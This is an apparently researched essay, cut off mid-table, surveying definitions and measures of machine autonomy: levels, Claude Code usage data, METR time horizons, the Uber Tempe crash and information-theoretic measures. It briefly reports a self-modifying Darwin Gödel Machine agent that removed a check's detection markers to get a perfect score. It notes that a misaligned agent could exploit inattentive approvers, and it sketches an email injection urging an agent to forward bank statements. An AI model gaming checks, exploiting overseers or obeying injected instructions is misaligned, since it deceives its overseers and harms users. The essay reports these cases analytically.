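Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and colleagues argued against ranking autonomy by numbered levels in a 2013 article, "The Seven Deadly Myths of 'Autonomous Systems'". The first myth is that autonomy has only one dimension, and the second is that levels of autonomy give engineers a sound scientific basis for planning. They distinguish self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A machine can have much of one and little of the other, and both vary with the task and the situation, so a single level hides important differences.

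OpenAI's Dots, for example, do background research without asking anyone, but their users have to approve every purchase. An average of these two levels of autonomy would describe neither activity. An autonomy certificate would record the highest level, which comes from the read-only research, so a user worried about her money would learn nothing from it about purchases.

Even the order of the levels can be hard to defend. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, the lowest level seems to let an agent do more than the next level does. An agent at the lowest level carries out small tasks when a person calls on it, while an agent at the next level only makes suggestions and leaves all execution to people.

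One reply from people who still use levels is to apply them to something smaller than a whole machine. In 2000 Sheridan, with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, split automation into gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and let each have its own level. SAE's levels apply to the driving feature in use, so one car can be at level 2 in the city and level 3 in a highway traffic jam. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) rates single conversations on a five-step scale by Shao and colleagues, from "AI handles alone" to "complete human involvement".

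Another reply is to keep the level and report a number beside it. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), which is about AI systems for chemistry, suggests a human-intervention rate:

R = (points where a human must approve) ÷ (consequential decisions in the workflow)

If a system makes 50 such decisions and must get approval for five, R is 0.1. A second system at the same level might need approval for 25, making R 0.5. The rate distinguishes these systems even though their level is the same, but it doesn't show whether the five approvals cover the most important decisions.

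*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five levels of Feng and colleagues to help sort a company's agents into risk tiers, with stricter controls for higher levels. A company with hundreds of agents can't study each one in depth before deciding which to review first, and a coarse label may be good enough for that decision.

These replies mostly concede the objection, because once each function of a machine has its own level, the machine as a whole no longer has one. That seems right, and it means a law or contract that refers to "a level 4 agent" should specify which of the agent's activities the level applies to.

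### Timing the gaps between inputs

Levels mostly describe what designers expect people to do. Usage logs can show what people actually do. (Some researchers use information theory instead, to measure how far a machine's own states determine its behavior.)

The largest study of this kind is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions. Part of the data comes from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. For each turn, the researchers measured how long the agent worked before it finished, stopped to ask a question or was interrupted by the user.

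The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over several months. The longest turns got longer, however. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

Turn length grew smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them, and that users were growing more confident and trying more ambitious work. That is plausible, but turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and so looks less autonomous. Anthropic sells a mode that produces output 2.5 times as fast. If turn length depended only on output speed, this mode would cut a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes without changing what the human does. The number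 of users also doubled between January and mid-February, so the later figures describe a different group.

The study also counted approvals and interruptions. By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action, but they can turn on automatic approval for all actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with around 750 did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

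Anthropic's explanation is that people move from checking each step in advance to watching and stepping in when needed. Someone who has just approved an action has little reason to interrupt it. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and not every interruption is a correction. The largest share of interruptions, 32 percent, supplied missing technical context or corrected something. Another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because people already had enough help to continue alone.

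Agents also stop themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. A short turn can therefore mean that a person interrupted the agent, the agent had a question, or the task was small.

A second data source, a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, is broader but less detailed. A human appeared to be involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Claude classified the actions, and the researchers found by checking manually that it sometimes labeled a human as involved when none was, so the true percentages are probably lower.

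Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tries to measure how much people decide when they work with a coding agent, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20 percent of the execution decisions (how to do it). Each prompt led to about 10 agent actions, with about five for novices and 12 for experts, so the people who knew most about a task got the most unattended work from each prompt.

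### What the code allows

Researchers can also assess an agent without running it. Cihon and colleagues inspected the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, a free software framework for AI agents. Three researchers scored each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. The two impact attributes are the actions the system can take and the environment in which it can take them. The three oversight attributes are how the agents' interactions are arranged, how the system consults people, and whether anyone can see what it is doing.

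The attribute most relevant to operational independence depends on a single setting, "human_input_mode". With "always", the agent asks for human input after every step. With "terminate", it continues until it gets a command to stop. With "never", it doesn't wait for human input once it has started. Seven of the ten applications scored "higher" on this attribute, meaning their agents never consult the user.

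The researchers agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.65 for consulting humans but only 0.30 for actions, because developers can add tools that are hard to find by looking at the framework's settings.

Code inspection is cheap and avoids the risk of running a dangerous agent to test it. But a setting can be misleading. An agent set to "always" may have an automatic reply that lets it continue after a delay if nobody answers. That moves it from level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale to something like level 6, since a lack of response now counts as approval. An application may also have one agent that consults the user while a dozen others work unattended. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks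 it after every mouse click, and suggest that the answer might depend on which actions need approval.

Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a first step but object that it misses how people and agents interact. Another drawback is that the impact attributes, though useful for assessing danger, do not measure independence. An agent that can run any command on a computer scores "higher" on actions even if a person approves every command.

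### Long tasks and long runs

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes a measure called the time horizon. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, that human experts have also attempted. For each model, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time an expert needs. The 50 percent time horizon is the expert time at which the predicted chance of success is 50 percent. People often mistake the time horizon for the length of time an agent can work alone.

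The hours in a time horizon are the hours a human expert would need for a task. A model with a five-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that would take an expert five hours, and it may finish in one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that the horizon is not the length of time agents can act autonomously.

The horizon can't measure independence, because every model in the test works without human help and only the difficulty of the tasks varies. A model with a horizon of many hours could still have to ask permission before opening a file when used in an office. For this reason, Anthropic warns against comparing its longest turns, at about 42 minutes, with the nearly five-hour horizon METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.5.

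The confusion is understandable, because METR (2026) itself describes the method as a way of measuring "autonomous capabilities". *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's chart as the length of tasks that agents "can complete autonomously". Yet it defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent can decide on and execute actions independently. It explains that approval checkpoints in the software around the model govern this degree, and METR's chart does not cover those checkpoints.

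Recent estimates of the time horizon are high but imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the test contained few very long tasks. Even after METR enlarged it in January 2026, only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. When METR added a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows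 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

The horizon is easy to misread, even as a measure of capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google report about their own internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long.

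### Two agents, one hour

Measures of human involvement can give very different results. In a hypothetical example, two coding agents each work for an hour and make 60 consequential decisions.

Agent A must ask for approval every five minutes. Its developer approves all 12 requests and spends two seconds on each, which is hardly enough time to read it. Agent B never has to ask for approval, but its developer follows its work. After 40 minutes she interrupts it, spends six minutes reading what it has done, and tells it to take a different approach. It then works for another 20 minutes.

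| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | More independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human inputs | 12 | 1 | B |
| Longest run without input | 5 minutes | 40 minutes | B |
| Required approvals per decision | 12 ÷ 60 = 0.2 | 0 ÷ 60 = 0 | B |
| Human time spent on inputs | 24 seconds | 6 minutes | A |
| Interruptions | 0 | 1 | A |
| Inputs that changed the agent's course | 0 | 1 | A |

The first three measures reflect how much an agent needs a person or how long it works without one, and the last three reflect how much the person contributed. Agent A's developer contributed almost nothing, since the agent would have done the same work if its requests had been approved automatically.

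The first group of measures suits questions about what an agent will do when nobody is there, and the second suits questions about whether a human shaped the result. A rule that required approval for every important step would favor agent A, although agent B had much better supervision that day. Anthropic opposes such rules on similar grounds, and argues that what matters is whether people can monitor an agent and step in. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the argument is sound regardless.

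Feng and colleagues call agent A's problem "rubber stamping" and treat preventing it as an open question for L4 agents. They also worry that a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its user's, could exploit an inattentive approver to carry out risky actions.

### The operator in Tempe

Someone could at least spot the two-second approvals in Agent A's record. When a supervisor's only job is to watch, there may be nothing in the record at all.

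On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator behind the wheel was responsible for watching the road and taking over if something went wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

The car had been under computer control for 19 minutes. It first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, while traveling at 44 miles per hour. Over the next few seconds, the software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each switch it discarded its record of her movement. With 1.2 seconds left, it identified a collision risk that called for hard braking. But Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay before any such braking, to keep the car from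 reacting to false alarms. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

The operator had looked back up at the road only about a second before the car hit Herzberg. The board concluded that her cell phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber was relying on her to do so. It disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

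The car was officially under constant human supervision but had very little in practice, and neither its assigned level nor its intervention record would have shown this. An operator who watched the road perfectly for 19 uneventful minutes would also have given no input. A low intervention rate can mean that the machine is doing well or that nobody is paying attention, and distinguishing the two requires evidence about the operator.

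Uber had such evidence in the recordings from a camera pointed at the car's operator. The company could have used them to see how well its operators were watching the road, but the board found that it rarely reviewed them. A few months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

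## Control over a system's own actions and internal state

Other definitions concern what happens inside a machine rather than what the people around it do. The best known is from Wooldridge and Jennings's survey *Intelligent Agents* (1995). They define an autonomous agent as one that operates "without the direct intervention of humans or others" and has "some kind of control" over its actions and internal state. They also expect an agent to communicate with other agents, respond promptly to changes around it and take the initiative in pursuing goals.

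The first half of the definition is close to the Etzionis' phrase "independently of real-time human input", but it is broader because "others" includes software. A coding agent that takes every step on the orders of a second agent is not autonomous by this definition, even if no human is involved. The wording is also vaguer, because it is unclear whether instructions written the night before count as "direct" intervention.

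### What control adds

A porch light with a light sensor shows why the second half of the definition matters. The lamp can turn on at dusk and off at dawn for years without anyone touching it. But the light falling on the sensor determines whether the lamp is on, regardless of what the lamp did earlier. The porch light therefore acts without intervention but has no control over its internal state.

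Many thermostats narrowly meet this definition of control, which requires that a system's earlier state help determine its next one. To keep the heater from switching on and off every few seconds, manufacturers set it to start at one temperature and stop at a higher one, such as 19 and 21 degrees. At 20 degrees, the heater may be on or off, depending on whether it was already on.

In *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (1998), Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge count thermostats as autonomous, along with nuclear reactor control systems and xbiff, a small Unix program that shows an icon when new email arrives. They do not call these systems agents, because they reserve that word for systems that are also flexible. A flexible system responds in good time, takes the initiative and interacts with others when appropriate. They add that some researchers use "autonomy" more strictly, for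 systems that learn from experience.

Neither paper explains how much control is enough. A stricter reading would require that nothing outside a system can change its state unless the system allows it. Some ordinary software comes close to this. Programmers often write programs as "objects", bundles of data that other programs can change only through the object's own routines. An object that represents a bank account can reject any change that would take its balance below zero. This gives the object a lot of control over its internal state, but it has very little over its actions, because any program with access can usually make it act by running its routines.

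Humans would also fail the stricter reading. In *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, Sanchis (2007) objects that humans do not fully control their internal state or their actions, although nobody seriously doubts that they are at least partly autonomous. For example, a person cannot end a fever by deciding to, and may flinch at a loud noise before noticing.

Sanchis thinks autonomy should be judged for one attribute of an agent at a time, such as the ability to move or to copy itself, and not for the agent as a whole. In his model, an agent is autonomous with regard to an attribute if it has several ways of using that attribute, its inputs do not fully determine which one it chooses, and it can change its choice while it runs.

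Sanchis built a program that traveled around a network of Linux computers, collected the names of logged-in users and emailed them to its owner. It could either jump to a random computer or follow a circular route. One part of the program used fixed rules to choose how to move. Another part then randomly chose whether to keep that decision, switch to random jumps or stop altogether. Sanchis considers the program autonomous in movement but not in perception, because it had only one way of perceiving.

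Taking one attribute at a time answers the objection about humans well. The random part is harder to defend. Sanchis includes it so that nobody can reliably command the agent, but a program that stops because of a random number doesn't control itself either.

### Autonomous from whom, and for which goal

Wooldridge and Jennings credit their definition to the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi. His *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995) treats autonomy as a relation. His lecture *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011) gives its terms: X is autonomous from Y, in a certain context, with respect to a certain goal.

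As with the car that parks itself, whether a system is autonomous depends on the other party, the task and the context. A driverless taxi is autonomous from the staff at the remote center when it drives on an ordinary street, but not when it reaches a roadblock that its software cannot interpret.

An agent can be independent of another agent or of its environment. Castelfranchi calls independence from the environment "stimulus autonomy". It raises the problem, which he associates with Descartes, of how behavior can be an agent's own when outside events cause it.

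Castelfranchi argues that a stimulus alone does not determine what an agent with a goal will do. The agent compares the stimulus with its goal and acts only if the goal is not satisfied. He calls this way of responding "cognitive reactivity". For example, when a room is at 18 degrees, a thermostat turns on the heater if the dial is set to 20, but not if it is set to 16. Stimulus autonomy in this sense does not require an agent to ignore the world, as a wound-up clock does.

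By this test alone, a thermostat has a little autonomy from the temperature. But Castelfranchi also expects behavior to depend on things that are not present, especially results the agent anticipates. A simple thermostat does not anticipate anything, whereas a driverless taxi that slows down because its software predicts that a cyclist will swerve is responding to an event that may never happen.

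Autonomy from other agents requires control over one's own beliefs and goals. Castelfranchi proposes a "double filter" against influence. The filter on beliefs lets in only what is relevant and credible, so promises and threats have no effect on it. A person can pay someone to say that the earth is flat, but she can't pay him to believe it. The filter on goals lets in another agent's goal only if adopting it serves some goal that the agent already has. (Castelfranchi thinks that the deepest form of autonomy is having goals of one's own, and not only a free choice of means.)

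These filters give a clear meaning to "control over internal state" for software that reads other people's text. Suppose an email tells a personal agent such as a Dot to forward its user's bank statements. With a working filter, the agent would register that the sender wants the statements, then check whether sending them serves its user. Without one, it would adopt the sender's goal as soon as it read the message. The agent would act without its user's input either way, so a definition that mentions only user input cannot distinguish the two cases.

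### Changing state without a stimulus

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) call a system autonomous if it can change its state without a stimulus, a definition that does not use the word "control". They wanted to show that software can do good or evil without free will or mental states, so they needed conditions for agency that do not mention a mind. Their other two conditions are interactivity, which means changing state in response to a stimulus, and adaptability, which means changing the rules by which the state changes.

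A wound-up clock is autonomous by Floridi and Sanders's definition because its hands move without a stimulus, but it is not interactive. A simple thermostat is interactive, but its heater switches only when the temperature changes, so it is not autonomous. Jennings and colleagues would call it autonomous. Floridi and Sanders would too if its maker added a timer that turned the heat down at eleven every night.

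Their verdicts also depend on what they call the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to track. Suppose a neighbor tracks only the porch lamp and the people who come near it. He sees the lamp turn on when nobody has touched it, so at his level it is autonomous. An electrician who also tracks the daylight sees the lamp respond directly to the fading light every evening, so at that level it is not autonomous.

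Chatbots raise the same issue. A user who asks a question twice often gets two different answers, because the software picks its words partly at random. To her, something other than her question seems to determine the answer. But an engineer who records the random numbers can treat them as one more input and, in principle, reproduce each answer exactly.

Even if control of internal state is a fact about how a system works, someone must first choose which variables to consider, and some choices are better than others. A neighbor may think a porch light is autonomous only because he left out the variable that drives it. A sensible extra requirement is that a system should still count as autonomous when observers add more outside variables. A clock passes this test, since nothing in the room explains when its hands move. A robot vacuum that starts at nine every morning passes if its timer is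 inside the machine, but fails if the schedule is on the manufacturer's server, because an observer who adds network traffic will find a command that arrives at nine.

### What a system can change in itself

Adaptability is about changing one's own rules, and many parts of a machine could count as rules. In *Autonomy in AI Systems*, Walsh, Mahesh and Trumbach (2021) classify AI systems by which parts people fix and which parts the system can choose for itself. Two of their seven types concern carrying out decisions and setting objectives. The other five concern the system's data and its model, the procedure that turns the data into a decision.

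| What the system can change | Example | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| When it updates its data | A store's system decides when to include new sales figures | Small |
| Where it gets its data | The same system finds that it knows too little about customers and contacts credit bureaus | Unreliable sources, breaches of privacy |
| How it converts its data | A vision system adjusts after someone moves the camera | Errors in the conversion |
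| The parameters of its model | A production forecast changes its settings as data come in | Small, if people set limits |
| The type of model | A hiring system switches from a decision tree to a neural network | Decisions that nobody can explain in court |

The list is more useful than asking whether a system "controls itself", because an engineer can answer each part of it. The low rating for parameters is doubtful, though. Walsh and colleagues have in mind a forecast with a maximum and minimum set by people. But the car whose learning rule raises its top speed to match the traffic also changes only one parameter, and it breaks the law. In a large neural network, the parameters determine nearly everything the system does, so a system allowed to change them can change almost any of its behavior.

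Most current AI agents do not have permission to change their language model's parameters, because developers usually freeze them before release. The material around the model does change, including the text of the current task, saved notes, connected accounts and available tools. A personal agent that decides which websites to search has some control over its data sources but none over its parameters.

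A system with fixed parameters can still control its internal state. Suppose a coding agent finds that a test fails for reasons unrelated to its task, and saves a note to skip that test. The next morning it reads the note and skips the test. Its own earlier activity determined what it did, without any instruction from a person or change to its parameters. If the note was wrong, the agent may repeat the mistake for weeks. The developer can fix this by deleting the line from the file, which is much easier than finding the same mistake among a model's parameters.

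### Agents that rewrite their own code

Some experimental agents can also change the program that surrounds the model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues described the best-known example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in a 2025 paper of that name. It begins with one simple coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. A language model analyzes a record of that agent's failures and proposes an improvement, and the agent writes the change into a copy of its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming problems and keeps it if it still works, even if it scores lower than its parent, because a weak version may lead to a good one later.

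After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of a set of problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, up from 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Among other things, the agents had given themselves better editing tools and a procedure for producing several solutions and choosing the best.

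The parameters of the underlying language model stayed the same. People wrote the rule for picking agents from the archive, and the agents could not change it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang, Piękos and colleagues presented later in 2025, picks agents by how well their descendants do instead of by their own scores, but people wrote that rule too. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a system that can also rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements.

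It is unclear which system modifies itself in these experiments. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine writes a changed copy of itself, and the original stays unchanged in the archive. The system that changes itself is therefore either a line of descent or the whole setup, including the archive and the tests. If it is the whole setup, then the system includes the rule that people wrote, which it does not control.

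Control over code can also weaken supervision. In one Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, the researchers wanted agents to stop inventing results for tools they had never run. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' check used to detect invented results.

### Measuring how far a system determines its next state

"Some kind of control" suggests that control comes in degrees. In *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008) propose a way to measure it, which they call tentative. An observer predicts a system's next state from the environment's past alone, then predicts it again with the system's current state added. The more the second prediction improves on the first, the more autonomous the system is.

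The measure uses entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty in a set of outcomes. If the outcomes have probabilities p, the entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47, and an outcome that is already known has 0. The measure of autonomy is then

A = H(next state, given the environment's past) − H(next state, given the environment's past and the system's current state)

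The autonomy measure A is the mutual information between consecutive states of the system, conditional on the environment. It is high only if the system's current state helps determine its next state and the environment alone does not determine it.

The simplest test cases are machines whose whole state is one bit, 0 or 1. At each step, the machine receives an input of 0 or 1, chosen by a fair coin flip that is independent of everything before it.

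A copier sets its state to whatever the input was, as the porch light does with daylight. The input fully determines the next state, so the first entropy is 0. Knowing the machine's current state as well can't reduce it further, so the second entropy is also 0 and A = 0 − 0 = 0.

A coin-flipper ignores the input and picks its next state at random. Knowing the input leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the next state, and knowing the current state as well still leaves 1 bit, so A = 1 − 1 = 0. Neither the environment nor the coin-flipper itself determines the next state. The measure does not count randomness as autonomy, which is a point in its favor, whereas Sanchis's definition requires randomness.

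A toggler ignores the input and always switches state, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. If the observer does not know which state it started in, the next state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, even given the input, so the first entropy is 1 bit. Once the observer learns the current state, he knows the next one for certain, so the second entropy is 0 and A = 1 − 0 = 1. A toggler that stays put one time in ten would score 1 − 0.47 = 0.53.

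The highest score a one-bit machine can get is one bit, and the toggler gets it just by alternating between its two states. A switch that nobody ever touches gets the same score if the observer does not know its position, because its current state determines its next one. Bertschinger (2009) reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory. The measure detects whether a system's past matters to its future, but not whether the system does anything useful or complicated with that past.

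### When the system and its surroundings act together

A bedside lamp with a push button causes a different problem. Each press switches the lamp between on and off. An observer who knows only the input, which is whether the button is pressed, cannot tell whether the lamp will be on. An observer who also knows the lamp's current state can, so A = 1 − 0 = 1. The lamp scores as high as the toggler, although it changes only when someone presses the button.

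Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, which arises whenever a system and its environment jointly determine what happens. They also propose a simpler measure, A*, for systems that have full control over their environment. A* measures how much information a system's current state provides about its next state when the observer ignores the environment. With random presses, the lamp's A* is 0 because its current state alone doesn't help predict its next one.

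| One-bit machine | Next state | A | A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | Same as the input | 0 | 0 |
| Coin-flipper | Random | 0 | 0 |
| Toggler | Opposite of its current state | 1 | 1 |
| Untouched switch | Same as its current state | 1 | 1 |
| Push-button lamp | Opposite if someone presses, otherwise the same | 1 | 0 |

Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, separate the two cases by splitting A into two parts. The first is information that only the system's own state provides, which accounts for the toggler's whole bit. The second is information that appears only when an observer combines the system's state with the environment's, which accounts for the lamp's whole bit. Ingel and colleagues suspect that the first part alone may be the better measure of autonomy, but leave the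 matter open.

The measure A can also be misleading when a system affects its surroundings. If a robot writes every decision on a whiteboard, an observer who has read the whiteboard already knows the robot's state, so adding that state improves his prediction very little. The robot then scores close to 0 even though the environment doesn't control it. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore recommend A* for a system with full control over its environment. Most machines and their surroundings influence each other, so observation alone may not reveal which of them produced a pattern. If researchers know how the parts affect one another, they can use a causal version of the measure.

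Causal measures require intervention. In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) explains that a researcher can put a system into each of its possible states and see what follows, instead of waiting for those states to occur. A taxi's emergency routine may never run during a month of observation, so it would add nothing to a score based on that month. Albantakis compared many measures on small artificial networks that had evolved to solve a navigation task. Networks can solve the task equally well and still differ internally, so performance alone does not show how much a network relies on its own state. Scores based on observation also depend on the task the network was doing, so they do not describe the network alone.

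### Prediction error and learning agents

Anil Seth's *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling* (2007) uses prediction error instead of entropy to measure autonomy. Seth considers a system autonomous if adding its own past to the past of outside variables improves predictions of its future. He adapted the idea from Granger causality, in which one series of data "causes" another if it helps to predict the other series.

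A researcher calculates this "G-autonomy" by fitting two regressions. One predicts the system's next value from the past values of the outside variables, and the other also uses the system's own past values. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first regression's error variance to the second's. If adding the system's own past reduces the error variance from 4 to 1, the score is ln 4, or about 1.39. If it doesn't change the variance, the score is ln 1, or 0.

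The method is easier to apply to real data, because fitting a regression takes far fewer observations than estimating every probability. In *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, Seth (2010) tested it on simulated predators and prey and found that evolution increased their autonomy. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010) later reformulated the measure with a version of Granger causality that handles groups of variables together.

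Seth's approach is closely related to the entropy approach. Barnett, Barrett and Seth proved in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that Granger causality and a standard entropy measure of influence are equivalent for normally distributed data. The one-bit machines' data are not normally distributed, so the two approaches can disagree about them. Linear regression finds no pattern in the push-button lamp's behavior, so the lamp's G-autonomy is 0 although A is 1. The toggler scores even higher than before, because its own past predicts it perfectly, which makes the second error zero and the score infinite.

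Scores for learning agents are more informative, because researchers can compare one agent under different conditions. Ingel and colleagues trained agents to imitate a repeating sequence of actions, such as 2, 1, 1. At each step, they hid the current item with a fixed probability, and when it was hidden the agent had to rely on its memory. A was a small part of the total information about the agent's next state when they hid items half the time or less, but became the dominant part when they hid them more often.

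The measure therefore detected a real difference in how the agents worked. But the agents with higher scores were the ones that could see less. By this measure, covering a driverless taxi's cameras could make it more autonomous, which would be a strange result. The scores also rose during most of training and then fell toward the end. The researchers suggest that behavior close to the best possible leaves an agent less freedom, so an agent that has mastered its task can score lower than one still learning it.

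### Where the system ends

Each of these measures needs a boundary between the system and its environment, and moving the boundary changes the score. If the notes that the coding agent saves for itself count as part of the environment, A is low, because the environment's past explains much of what the agent does next. Counting them as part of the agent makes A high, because the agent's own past then explains the same behavior, even though the agent works in exactly the same way.

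*The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) proves that the autonomy measures A and A* never decrease when a system's boundary expands to include more of the environment. Someone who wants a machine to look more autonomous can therefore count its charger, server or owner as part of it.

Krakauer and colleagues apply this in biology to find individuals without deciding in advance whether to look for cells, ants or colonies. They propose adding variables to a candidate individual until the additions no longer improve how well its state predicts its own future. They also measure how much new information flows in from outside, and look for additions that reduce it. The second measure is needed because two unconnected togglers in different cities would score 2 bits together on the first, and so would seem to form one individual. No information flows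 into either toggler, so joining them doesn't reduce the inflow.

That second check helps find a boundary, but it does not make the score a better guide to autonomy. A score in bits grows with the amount a system stores, even if the system does nothing else. A 64-gigabyte memory card full of random data, lying in a drawer, would score 512 billion bits, because each bit stays the same from one moment to the next.

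## Who sets the machine's goals and rules

Some definitions measure autonomy by a system's control over its internal state, regardless of its aims. Under others, a machine is autonomous only if the goals it pursues or the rules it follows are in some sense its own. It is hard to say in what sense, since somebody built the machine, usually for a purpose.

### An agenda of its own

In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) compared ten definitions then in use and added their own to separate agents from ordinary programs. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", in a way that affects what it senses later.

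Franklin and Graesser use "its own agenda" broadly, to include both goals "designed in by some other agent" and the drives that animals evolved. In this sense, an agenda is a system's own if the system carries it, whoever put it there. They admit that a thermostat and a bacterium both qualify.

The agenda requirement excludes very little. Franklin and Graesser's usual example of a program that is not an agent is payroll software. They exclude it because its output does not normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then waits until someone calls it again. Neither reason concerns goals, since payroll software is for paying employees just as a thermostat is for keeping a room warm. A land mine presumably fails as well, because its one action destroys it and it can't sense anything afterward. In practice, the definition picks out systems that keep interacting with their surroundings,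 and the word "own" adds almost nothing.

### Learned or built in

In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (1995) say that a system has autonomy to the extent that its behavior is "determined by its own experience", and lacks it to the extent that it relies on what its designer knew. They give the example of a clock whose manufacturer knew when the owner would travel from California to Australia, and built in a mechanism to move the hands at the right moment. The clock would be correct after the trip, but the intelligence would seem to belong to its designer. They acknowledge in a footnote that others use the word for machines "not under the immediate control of a human", and say that their own sense is stronger.

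Russell and Norvig also have a practical reason for the criterion, since built-in assumptions fail when circumstances change. After laying her eggs, a dung beetle fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance to her nest. If someone takes the ball away, she still goes through the motions of plugging the nest without it. Russell and Norvig do not require complete autonomy from the start, though, because an agent with no built-in knowledge would have to act at random until it had learned something.

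Responding to the environment is not enough to meet the criterion. Russell and Norvig describe a program that looks up each action in a table covering every possible sequence of inputs. For chess, the table would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries. Even if somebody could build such a table, the program would have "no autonomy at all", because its designer would have settled every response in advance. A simple thermostat lacks autonomy for the same reason, though its table would be much shorter. The Nest thermostat has some autonomy, because it learns a household's preferences.

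Language models are harder to classify because Russell and Norvig's criterion does not settle whether training counts as a model's own experience. A coding agent gets most of its skill from training before its release. If that training counts as experience, the agent is highly autonomous. But developers chose the text and exercises, so training could also count as built-in knowledge. Only what the agent learns on the job, such as the notes it saves, would then count toward its autonomy.

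The criterion also doesn't address who sets the agent's goals. Russell and Norvig want a standard of success "imposed by some authority" outside the agent. For a vacuuming agent, the standard might be the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. They warn that a clever agent would then carry in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. Such an agent could have learned everything it knows from experience, which would make it very autonomous by their criterion, but someone else would still have chosen its standard of success. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, repeat the criterion and add that an autonomous agent "can always say 'no'". This is a separate requirement, since a robot vacuum that has learned every room in the house still cannot decline to clean.

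### Executive autonomy and goal autonomy

In Castelfranchi's terms, a system has executive autonomy if it is free to choose the means to a goal that someone else has set. It has goal autonomy, which he also calls motivational autonomy, if it has goals of its own. A driverless taxi that picks its route to the passenger's destination has executive autonomy. To have goal autonomy, it would at least need some control over whether to go there.

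Castelfranchi also lists where goals come from. The examples in this table are new, but the four origins are his.

| Origin of the goal | In a person | In a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Built in | Hunger makes her want food | Programmers write "clean the floor" into a vacuum |
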